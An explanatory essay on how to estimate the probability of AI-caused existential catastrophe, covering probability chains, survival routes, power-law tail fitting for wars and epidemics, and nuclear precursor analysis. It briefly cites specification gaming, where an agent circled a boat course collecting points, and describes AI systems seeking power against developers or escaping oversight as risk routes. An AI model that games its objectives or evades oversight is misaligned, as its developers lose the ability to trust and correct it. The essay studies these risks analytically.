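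Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, gives a shorter version, which also ends with permanent disempowerment and the judgement that this is an existential catastrophe. The review concentrates on the earlier steps. Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally without achieving their purpose. One agent, rewarded for hitting targets along a boat-race course, went round in circles collecting points and never finished. But no example had been catastrophic, so there was no direct evidence that specification gaming could cause a catastrophe. Hadshar also interviewed six researchers, none of them sceptics, and several said that such examples were only a small part of their reasons for concern.

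### Catastrophes that never look like one

Everything so far assumes that an existential catastrophe begins with a disaster that people would recognise. Sienicki and Sienicki have a formula that drops this assumption:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. E is an existential outcome, defined as human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three, given that C has happened. The first part of the sum is therefore the probability of C times the probability that C ends in E, which is 1 − Q.

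The second part covers existential outcomes that arrive without any such catastrophe, for example through a gradual loss of human influence. Leaving it out means assuming its probability is zero. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 1 per cent and one catastrophe in 100 becomes permanent. The first part is then 1 in 10,000. If the second part is 1 in 1,000, an analyst who considers only catastrophes leaves out ten elevenths of the total.

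The Sienickis call the formula an accounting identity. It follows from the rules of probability whatever the world is like, so it cannot be evidence that any of these outcomes is likely. But it does prevent some errors, such as estimating the chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and loss of influence separately and then multiplying them to get Q. That would be right only if the three were independent given that the catastrophe had happened, but a single cause could bring about all of them.

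Another error is to judge a safety measure by Q alone. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and one catastrophe in 100 is permanent. A safety measure then prevents nine tenths of the recoverable catastrophes and half of the permanent ones. Nearly one in 20 of the remaining catastrophes is permanent, so the world looks less able to recover, but only because the measure prevented a larger share of the recoverable ones. The chance of a permanent outcome by this route has halved, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent.

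### How the multiplication goes wrong

The more links a chain has, the lower the product tends to be. Ten links at 90 per cent each multiply to 35 per cent, and twenty to 12 per cent. These results are correct if 90 per cent is right for every link. But people are often reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step they list lowers the answer, even if it isn't a real obstacle.

In August 2015, *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, by the forecaster Nate Silver, gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. It divided the campaign into six stages and gave him a 50 per cent chance of surviving each. Trump won the nomination. The estimate had a visible flaw, although his win alone doesn't prove it wrong. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the sixth should be well above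 50 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A simple check is to merge two neighbouring links, estimate the merged link directly and see whether the overall probability changes.

Leaving out routes also makes the total too low. Carlsmith's premises describe AI systems that seek power against their developers' intentions. They don't cover a terrorist who uses an obedient system to make a weapon. The Sienickis list careless organisations and competition between developers as further routes. The total probability of catastrophe is the sum over all routes, provided that nobody counts the same outcome twice. A very low probability for one route therefore doesn't show that the total is low.

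The least obvious error comes from links with a shared cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. In the careless world, the chance of a serious failure this year is 0.1, and the chance that such a failure spreads is also 0.1. In the careful world, both chances are 0.001. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in might average each link's probability across the two worlds, get 0.0505 for both links, and multiply them to get about 0.0026.

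The right method is to multiply the links' probabilities within each world and then average the products. The product is 0.01 in the careless world and 0.000001 in the careful one, so the average is about 0.005, which is about twice the product of the averages. With three links of this kind, the correct average would be almost four times the product of the averages, and with four links nearly eight times.

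The product formula is fine here, but its second factor should be the chance of spread *given that a failure has happened*, not the overall chance of spread, 0.0505. A serious failure is a hundred times more likely in the careless world, so once one has happened, the careless world is about 99 per cent likely. The chance of spread is then about 0.099, and multiplying that by the chance of a failure, also 0.0505, gives the correct 0.005.

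This matters to arguments from a bounded failure, because here the failure is evidence about a later link. It nearly doubles the estimated chance of spread, from 0.0505 to 0.099. If people then contain the failure, the estimated chance that the next one will spread hardly falls, because containment is the usual result in both worlds. A kitchen with a pan fire, a broken smoke alarm and newspapers stacked beside the stove probably has a careless owner, though the burning pan alone is no evidence of how fires spread. Applying this argument to AI requires naming the shared cause and showing that it affects both links. A developer's habit of skipping basic precautions is a plausible candidate.

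Safeguards can share a cause of failure too. The Sienickis warn that protections which look separate may rely on the same communications, infrastructure or institutions, so counting them is less informative than checking what they depend on. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out interactions between the three defences, and they give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion meant that planes had to taxi on the runway. An estimate of the chance of a collision based on an ordinary day would have been badly wrong.

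### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They describe four routes:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
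- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where a single head is enough to survive. They multiply the chance that each route fails, given that the routes before it have failed, and work through several sets of numbers:

| Chance of success | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
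|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The strong optimist gives each route nine times the chance of success that the pessimist does, but their final estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers because they think every route faces serious obstacles. Oversight, for example, has to work for a very long time. If the yearly risk stayed at one in 1,000, the chance of destruction within 1,000 years would be 63 per cent.

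Their figures are hard to compare with Carlsmith's 5 per cent by 2070 because they cover the next few thousand years. They use "destroyed" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI systems rule but leave people considerable personal freedom, though the usual definition might include it.

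The method does make optimism harder to defend. Someone who gives extremely powerful AI a 50 per cent chance and puts the total risk below 5 per cent has to be more than 90 per cent confident that alignment or oversight will work. That much confidence is hard to justify just by pointing out that stories of destruction are speculative, because stories of survival are too.

A frightening but bounded accident may be evidence that oversight is weak, which raises the estimate of destruction. But Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are among the most plausible routes to a ban on dangerous AI research, so the same accident could also make a cultural plateau more likely. They recommend using accidents to press for a ban, but not causing them. Which effect is larger depends on how governments react, not just on the accident's size.

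The list of routes may be incomplete. Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned and beyond human control, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Leaving out such futures makes the estimated probability of destruction too high. If the moderate optimist adds this as a fifth route with a 50 per cent chance of success, the estimated risk falls from 6.25 to about 3.1 per cent.

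Dung concludes that counting survival routes gives an upper bound on the risk, while counting routes to destruction, as Carlsmith did, gives a lower bound. Researchers should use both, and if the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong. In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle and are willing to add the fifth route. They doubt that the overestimate is very large, just as a friend who skips a party usually does so for one of the obvious reasons.

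These are bounds only if the probabilities for the listed routes are right. A careless guess about alignment can make the upper bound too low, and Carlsmith's 40 per cent could make the lower bound too high. Comparing the two is still a useful test of consistency. Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10 per cent by 2070 is higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent for the next few thousand years. A person cannot consistently believe both unless the gap comes from their different definitions of catastrophe.

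## How to extrapolate from a record of small events to large ones

The hardest probability to estimate in the chain is the middle one, that a bounded failure grows into a global catastrophe. For some hazards, people can estimate it from past events of many sizes. Seismologists count a region's small earthquakes, measure how quickly the count falls as magnitude rises, and extend that pattern to estimate roughly how often an earthquake stronger than any on record would occur. Someone who cites 1,000 small AI failures as a sign of a huge one to come is often relying on the same method without doing the calculation.

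The method needs a size-frequency record, a list of events and their sizes. If the sizes roughly follow a bell curve, as adult heights do, extreme events are practically impossible, and nobody is ten times the average height. Many kinds of harm instead have a heavy tail, meaning very large events are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

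### Power laws and their index

The simplest heavy tail is a power law. Above some minimum size *m*, the share of events that reach size *x* or more is

share = (*m* / *x*)^*a*

The number *a* is the index. If it is 1, events at least ten times as large are ten times rarer. If it is 2, they are a hundred times rarer, and if it is 0.5, about three times rarer. The ratio is the same everywhere on the scale, so the probability falls by the same factor from ten deaths to 100 as from one million to ten million. Extrapolation assumes that the ratio stays the same beyond the largest recorded event.

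In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring these people in random order would see long runs of tiny ones and feel sure of the average until a giant changed it. A power law with an index of 1 or less has an infinite mean, and one with an index of 2 or less has an infinite variance. In either case, the average death toll of past events is a poor guide to future ones.

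Heavy tails can come from ordinary variation. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that epidemic death tolls have a very heavy tail although the growth rates of epidemics do not. Suppose an epidemic grows at rate *r* for a time *t*, so that it kills e^(*rt*) people, and the chance that *r* exceeds any given value falls off as e^(−*λr*). More than *x* people die only if *r* is above ln(*x*)/*t*. The chance of that is e^(−*λ* ln(*x*)/*t*), which equals *x*^(−*λ*/*t*), a power law with index *λ*/*t*. The index falls as *t* increases, so longer unchecked growth makes the tail heavier.

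Published indices are easy to misread because researchers use three conventions. Some report the index as defined above, which the figures below also use. Others report the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the index, so an exponent of 2.4 means an index of 1.4. Others report a shape parameter, ξ, which is 1 divided by the index.

### How quickly the error grows

Suppose a record holds 1,000 events that each killed at least ten people. One analyst thinks the index is 1.4 and another thinks it is 1.0. To find the expected number of events above 3,000 deaths, the first calculates 1,000 × (10/3,000)^1.4, which is about 0.34. The second gets about 3.3. The same sum for other sizes gives:

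| Deaths, at least | Expected events, index 1.4 | Expected events, index 1.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.34 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 8 billion | 3.4 in 10 billion | 1.25 in a million | 3,600 |

Each further tenfold increase in deaths multiplies the gap between the analysts' estimates by about 2.5. They could plan together for disasters that kill a few hundred people and still disagree almost completely about extinction.

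The estimate of the index is the number of events in the record divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of *x*/*m*. For five events with tolls of 12, 15, 20, 40 and 200, and a minimum of ten deaths, the logarithms add up to 5.66, so the index is 5/5.66, or about 0.88. Leaving out the event with 200 deaths would raise it to 1.5. The standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to move the estimate, is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of events. It is 0.4 for these five events and about 0.04 for 1,000 events with an index of 1.4.

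### Fitting a tail above a threshold

A power law usually describes only the larger events in a record. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, gives a reason for setting the smaller ones aside. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

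share of events above *u* that exceed *u* + *y* = (1 + ξ*y*/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here *u* is the threshold, β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with index 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail falls exponentially, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible event. An analyst can therefore test whether the tail is heavy instead of assuming it. The procedure has four steps:

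1. Choose the threshold. If it is too low, ordinary events distort the fit, and if it is too high, few events remain.
2. Estimate ξ and β from the events above it.
3. Multiply the curve by the fraction of all events that lie above the threshold.
4. Move the threshold, alter or drop some of the data, and see whether ξ stays about the same.

The method has a good practical record. Cirillo and Taleb (2020) mention in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* that the Dutch used it to decide how high to build their dykes. A dyke has to withstand a sea somewhat higher than any on record, produced by the same winds and tides. But an argument from small accidents to extinction may have to extrapolate across nine powers of ten. The mathematics guarantees the shape of the curve only as the threshold rises towards the most extreme possible events, and nobody can tell from a record of small events whether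 the threshold is high enough for that shape to hold.

### Terrorism, war and epidemics

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. Their database had 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, and the sizes of those with more than ten deaths fit a power law with an index of 1.4, plus or minus 0.1. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people by their count, leaving a bombing in Iraq with about 500 deaths as the largest event. They then drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats, fitted a tail to each sample, and calculated the chance of at least one attack as large as the one removed. The average was 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 20 to 41 per cent. When they also re-estimated the ten-death threshold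 for each sample, the average rose to 35 per cent and the interval widened to 18 to 67 per cent.

Two other curves fit the data about as well. The stretched exponential gave 19 per cent and the log-normal gave 11. Both eventually fall faster than any power law, but they nearly coincide with the fitted one over the observed range. All of these estimates support the conclusion that such an attack was not an outlier, but they already differ threefold at less than six times the size of the next-largest event. The power law's index is also uncertain. A standard error of 0.1 gives a 95 per cent interval from about 1.2 to 1.6, which is as wide as the gap between the two imaginary analysts. So even if the power law is the right curve, a fit to thousands of real attacks would leave a 3,600-fold uncertainty at eight billion deaths.

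Clauset and Woodard also forecast a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021 if deadly attacks continued at 2,000 a year, and a 4 to 12 per cent chance if they fell to 400. These forecasts assume that attack sizes are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that discussants questioned that assumption and the way of modelling extremes. One *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objected more generally to predicting rare events from history alone. This objection is much stronger for a century-long forecast than for a ten-year one.

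Wars have a heavier tail. Clauset's 2019 chapter, which restates results from 2018, covers 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the tail index is 0.53, plus or minus 0.07. If the causes of war have not changed, the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years is about 43 per cent.

Long quiet periods are normal when the distribution of war sizes has a heavy tail, so the relative peace since 1945 is weaker evidence of change than it looks. Only five wars that began between 1940 and 2003 killed more than 26,625 people in battle. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war stayed constant, and 62 per cent of them had a 64-year period at least that peaceful. The pattern would have to last about another century to be statistically convincing evidence of change.

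The war formula does not limit deaths to the number of people alive. Extrapolated far enough, it gives a war with eight billion battle deaths about once in 6,000 years and, absurdly, one with 80 billion about once in 20,000 years.

Cirillo and Taleb corrected for this when they studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC. They took the 2020 world population, 7.7 billion, as the upper limit *H*, and replaced each death toll *y* with

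*z* = *L* − *H* ln((*H* − *y*) / (*H* − *L*))

where *L* is the smallest toll that counts. The formula hardly changes tolls far below the limit. The Black Death's estimated 137.5 million deaths become about 139 million. But half the world's population becomes 5.3 billion, and a toll close to the whole population approaches infinity. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the generalised Pareto curve to the *z* values, which have no upper limit, and then converted the results back into deaths.

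The best threshold was about 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics. The shape parameter was 1.62, which corresponds to an index of 0.62. The corrected mean for epidemics above the threshold was 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the record, because a short record of a heavy tail usually lacks the very largest events. Under the fitted formula, about one such epidemic in 240 would kill half the world's population. Without the correction for the limit on deaths, the estimate would be about one in 200, so the limit lowers the estimate only slightly except for epidemics that kill almost everyone.

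*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* tested its fit by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20 per cent, and separately by dropping up to seven epidemics, 10,000 times each. The tail stayed very heavy. But the standard error of the shape parameter is 0.52, so the tail index could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7. The choice of curve is also uncertain. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that they are compatible with a power law, but that curves with less heavy tails could explain them equally well. Corral's *Scientific comment on "Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases"* (2020) compared the 72 epidemics with artificial data from a log-normal curve.

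*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, but the death toll and duration are known for only 182. The researchers measured intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and got an index of 0.71. Unlike earlier analysts, they let the number of new epidemics per year vary over time. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was expected once every 91 years on average around 1918, but is expected once every 400 years today (95 per cent interval 332 to 489).

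That interval is narrower than the evidence justifies. Marani and colleagues obtained it by randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50 per cent and refitting the curve, so it accounts for errors in the old death tolls but not for the possibility that the curve itself is wrong. *Pandemic risk* cites a modelling exercise for the insurance industry that put the yearly chance of an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5 to 1.0 per cent. Once in 400 years corresponds to a yearly chance of 0.25 per cent, so the two estimates differ by a factor of two to four, even for an event that has already happened.

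In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues extrapolated much further. They estimated that the expected interval between pandemics that kill most of humanity is under 12,000 years, assuming a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. They left this figure out of the main text of the published paper. Such a pandemic would be roughly 90 times as intense as the one in 1918, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the curve continuing unchanged.

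The four fits give very different answers to how much rarer an event becomes when its size goes up tenfold:

| Record | Index | Events ten times as large are rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks (Clauset and Woodard) | 1.4 | 25 |
| Epidemics, by intensity (Marani and colleagues) | 0.71 | 5 |
| Epidemics, by deaths (Cirillo and Taleb) | 0.62 | 4 |
| Interstate wars (Clauset) | 0.53 | 3 |

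### From anthrax letters to extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extended this kind of extrapolation to human extinction. They wanted to compare the value of preventing extinction from biological weapons with that of ordinary health security, and one of their three methods was a power law they called "naive."

For terrorism, they took an index of 0.5 from earlier work on attacks with chemical and biological weapons. The share of attacks that kill more than five billion people is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 14 in a million. They assumed one attack a year and a 10 per cent chance that five billion deaths would eventually lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

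The estimate for war used an index of 0.41, which implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. Multiplying this by a rate of one new war every two years, a 10 per cent chance that biological weapons would be the cause, and a 10 per cent chance that extinction would follow gives a risk of extinction from biological warfare of about 5 in 10 million a year.

Both calculations start the power law at a single death, which doesn't match the events they count. The terrorism formula applies only to attacks that kill someone, but the risk assessment that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used found deaths in only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents, the American anthrax letters of 2001, and a single death in 24 biological crimes. That amounts to one fatal attack about every 16 years, a rate that would divide the terrorism estimate by about 16. The war estimate is too low. If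 only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths count as wars, as in Clauset's data, the power law should start at 1,000, which multiplies the estimate by 17.

Another problem is that casualties include injuries, so an index for casualties need not hold for deaths. Their example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is the release of nerve gas in the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which injured thousands of people but killed only about a dozen.

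Millett and Snyder-Beattie presented these figures as rough first guesses that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The deadliest attack in that assessment, the anthrax letters, killed five people, so the terrorism calculation extrapolates nine orders of magnitude beyond it. Because the extrapolation is so long, raising the index from 0.5 to 0.6 would make the estimate more than nine times smaller.

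In *Exaggerating the Risks, Part 13*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that their estimates, like several other arguments, fail to overcome the doubts of many biosecurity and public health experts. He mainly disputes the claim, common among leading members of the effective altruism movement, that biological causes have a 1.0 to 3.3 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The power-law method does not support that claim, since it gives a probability of between 0.005 and 0.014 per cent over a century, at least 70 times lower than the bottom of that range.

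Millett and Snyder-Beattie anticipate sceptics by arguing that great uncertainty about a tiny probability tends to raise the risk, because it reduces confidence that the risk is really low. This is partly right. Suppose the index is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.0. The average probability that an attack kills five billion people is then about 7 in a million, over 100 times higher than the probability at the middle index of 0.75. But nearly all of that average comes from the heavier tail, where the index is 0.5. The answer therefore depends on how heavy a tail someone is willing to consider and how likely they think it is, and we can't determine either from the record of attacks.

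They also argue that their figures are conservative because the historical data leave out new technology, which could make advanced weapons cheap and easy to build. This may well be the best reason to worry about engineered pandemics, but it doesn't depend on the power law, so the case for it should rest on evidence about biotechnology.

### Why a tail can bend

A limit on size is the simplest reason for a tail to drop faster than the fitted curve. An earthquake can't break more fault than there is, and an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves* models yearly influenza deaths with a bounded Pareto distribution, which is a power law with a maximum.

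Human responses also affect the tail of the distribution, because people ignore a small outbreak of disease but close borders and develop vaccines for a large one. Marani and colleagues cite modelling which suggests that uncontrolled spread of Covid-19 would have caused up to eight times as many deaths in some countries. They excluded epidemics that ended because of vaccines or effective treatments, and all epidemics after 1945, so their curve describes a world with little effective medicine. Clauset and Woodard's terrorism data, by contrast, already reflect the effect of police and intelligence work in preventing attacks. An analyst who lowers an estimate to account for human responses has to know how much of their effect is already in the record.

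A response can also weaken as an event grows. Once hospitals are full, patients die whom doctors would normally save. The tail of the distribution then bends upwards, so extrapolating from small outbreaks underestimates how likely large ones are.

The physicist Didier Sornette uses the term "dragon king" for an extreme event too large to fit the curve for smaller ones, because an additional mechanism produced it. One of his examples is Paris, which is far larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest, since centuries of centralised government favoured the capital. Clauset and Woodard in effect tested whether the New York attack was a dragon king, and found no need to treat it as one. If AI accidents could include dragon kings, extrapolating from even an accurate record of small incidents would underestimate the danger.

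Small events are poor evidence about large ones when the mechanism behind them cannot cause harm on the larger scale. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so a letter full of it can kill only people who come into contact with the spores, and sending more letters could not kill five billion people. A contagious pathogen might, but an attack using one belongs to a different category. For estimating that risk, the share of past attacks that used contagious pathogens matters more than the sizes of the other attacks.

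Records that mix different categories can mislead in a similar way. International attacks, in which the attackers and victims come from different countries, make up only 12 per cent of Clauset and Woodard's data, but their index is about 0.93, compared with 1.4 for the whole tail. In a mixture of power laws, the group with the lowest index accounts for nearly all events above a large enough size, even if it is a small minority of the record. Anyone extrapolating should therefore fit that group separately, if it contains enough events.

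### What a catalogue of AI incidents can support

An index requires every event to have a size in the same unit. This makes the method hard to apply to the AI Incident Database, even though its more than 1,000 cases seem to be enough. A cancelled gym booking, a deleted company database and a set of lost temple photographs are hard to put on one scale, and all three would be zero on a scale of deaths. The AI Incident Database also includes cases that only nearly caused harm. These can be useful in other ways, as precursors of nuclear accidents are, but they have no size to put into the formula.

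It is also unclear what counts as one event. If a faulty model gives the same bad medical advice to 10,000 people, someone could record one large incident or 10,000 small ones. Recording one large incident makes the tail heavier than recording 10,000 small ones, even though the harm is the same.

Reporting bias can distort the index even when everyone agrees on how many people each event killed. Journalists are more likely to write about an accident that kills 200 people than one that kills 12. In the earlier example of 1,000 events with ten or more deaths and a true index of 1.4, about 40 events kill at least 100 people. If the catalogue includes all 40 but only one in five of the smaller events, it holds 232 events, of which 17 per cent kill at least 100 people, and the apparent index is about 0.77. Extrapolating this biased record to eight billion deaths gives an expected number of events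 about 100,000 times too high.

The usual remedy is to raise the threshold until the record above it is nearly complete. In this example that means using only events with at least 100 deaths, which restores the index to about 1.4. But that leaves only 40 events, so the standard error rises to about 0.2. An AI catalogue would probably have no events that large.

A rise in the number of failures recorded each year may mean that AI systems have become less reliable, that more people use them, or that more reporters look for their mistakes. Dividing by the amount of use helps account for growth in use, but not for increased attention from reporters.

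A record with no large disasters can still be consistent with a substantial risk of one. After 1,000 independent incidents without a large disaster, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the share that become one is about 0.3 per cent. If such incidents happened 300 times a year, a rate at that limit would produce almost one large disaster a year on average.

An index borrowed from another field can't make up for the missing large events. Starting from the same 1,000 events with ten or more deaths, the terrorism index of 1.4 and the war index of 0.53 give estimates for eight billion deaths that differ by a factor of 56 million. AI accidents might resemble either or neither, and anyone borrowing an index would first have to show that they grow in a similar way. The longest record of natural disasters wouldn't help much either, because AI is not a natural cause. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and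 Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, conclude from humanity's survival for 200,000 years that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000.

A catalogue of AI incidents can support more modest claims. It can show that a type of failure happens outside the laboratory, and in which products. If researchers record incidents the same way for several years and know how much people use a product, they can also estimate how often each type of failure will recur. With a common measure such as repair cost, they might extrapolate to a loss a few times larger than any so far, which would help an insurer.

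## How to read accidents and near misses

Near misses harm nobody, so records that measure events by deaths or repair costs leave them out. Safety engineers have still tried for almost a century to learn about disasters from them. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made the best-known attempt in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he claimed that out of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the harmless accidents at the base.

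### The accident triangle and its critics

Many safety managers concluded that reducing the number of small accidents would make severe ones proportionally rarer. Manuele (2017) lists this among the myths the profession should drop. Heinrich's evidence was also thin, and Judith Erickson, a safety consultant quoted in Safety+Health, questioned whether his work could be called research.

Minor accidents outnumber serious ones almost everywhere. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) finds some form of pyramid in most countries' statistics, including the European Union's. But a pyramid appears whenever severe outcomes are rarer than mild ones, whether or not the two have the same causes. The ratio also varies. A 1997 report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive gave 1 to 7 to 189, compared with Heinrich's 1 to 29 to 300.

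The number of incidents can fall sharply while the expected number of fatal accidents barely changes. Over ten years, a hypothetical factory has 1,000 trips and cuts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and ten leaks of flammable gas, each with a 1 in 20 chance of causing a fatal explosion. The expected number of fatal accidents is 0.6, with 0.1 from the trips and cuts and 0.5 from the leaks. Halving the trips and cuts would reduce the number of incidents by almost half, but the expected number of fatal accidents only to 0.55. Halving the leaks would barely change the number of incidents but would reduce the expected number of fatal accidents to 0.35.

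In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 people. The site's recorded injury rate for the previous year was well below the average for American refineries. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that this low rate had given a misleading picture of how well the refinery controlled its dangerous processes. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains. The explosion happened because workers starting up a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which then escaped through a vent stack and ignited. BP had not investigated smaller events that pointed to this danger. The board found eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack, and the tower's liquid level had been too high during most previous start-ups.

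Small accidents can help people prevent large ones, provided that both involve the same hazard. The safety researcher Linda Bellamy found this in 2015 when she compared minor, fatal and major accidents in the Netherlands by type of hazard. A fall from a ladder that breaks a wrist, unlike a cut finger, is useful evidence about fatal falls. The database behind this work held more than 30,000 workplace accidents but only 330 major-hazard accidents, in which a dangerous substance escaped (Bellamy, 2018), so there is much less evidence about the accidents that could kill many people at once.

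A small event is informative about a large one when both lie on the same causal path. An event that went part of the way to a worse accident is called a precursor. The releases from the Texas City stack were precursors of the explosion, while the refinery's sprained ankles were not. Anthrax letters are not precursors of a plague either.

### How nuclear regulators score a precursor

Precursors differ in how far along the path they went, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for measuring this. In 1978 a committee reviewing an early study of reactor risk recommended that the NRC analyse possible precursors as they appeared. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor's core partly melted, an inquiry called for systematic study of operating experience across the industry. The NRC then set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program.

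The programme tries to anticipate core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to break down. The analysis starts from an event tree, whose root is an initiating event such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power. The tree branches at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure, until every path ends in either a safe state or core damage. A second diagram, called a fault tree, shows how a system could fail through its pumps, valves, power supply or operators, and gives the probability for each branch of the event tree.

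The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. A contractor screens the reports that power companies must file about events at their reactors, and discards about 85 per cent of them.
2. An analyst changes the computer model of the plant to match the event. If a pump was broken, its probability of failure becomes 1.
3. Equipment that worked, or that nobody needed, normally keeps its usual probability of failure.
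4. The model multiplies the probabilities along each path to core damage and adds up the paths.

The result is the conditional core damage probability, meaning the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. Suppose that a plant loses grid power while one of its two emergency generators is broken. The other generator fails one time in 20, and the crew fails to restore power in time one time in 50. The conditional probability is 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 1,000. With both generators in order it would have been 1 in 20,000. (These numbers are invented and leave out the possibility that one flaw disables both generators.)

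If equipment was broken but no initiating event occurred, the analysts calculate how much the defect raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. They take the probability with the defect and subtract the probability for the same period without it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classes an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, as "important" at one in 10,000 and as "significant" at one in 1,000. The threshold for a precursor is sometimes higher for initiating events, because even a routine shutdown carries a little risk. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford reactor in Louisiana. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million but did not count the fire as a precursor, because the threshold for that plant was 18 in a million.

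According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005 and found only 262 in which the probability of core damage exceeded one in a million. A catalogue of AI incidents has had no such screening, so we can't infer much from its length about how many of its cases came close to anything worse.

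### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list dates from 2002. In February of that year, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down to refuel, and its staff inspected the nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's lid and found three leaking. During repairs one nozzle tipped over, and workers clearing boric acid deposits from around it found a cavity in the steel. According to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the cavity was about five inches long and four to five inches wide. The acid had eaten through the load-bearing steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining, about three eighths of an inch thick, to hold in the reactor's cooling water. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

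The plant had two other defects. If the lid had burst, pumps would eventually have had to return the spilled water to the core from a sump at the bottom of the building. Loose debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the sump's screen, and the high-pressure pumps would probably have failed if the water contained even a little fibrous debris.

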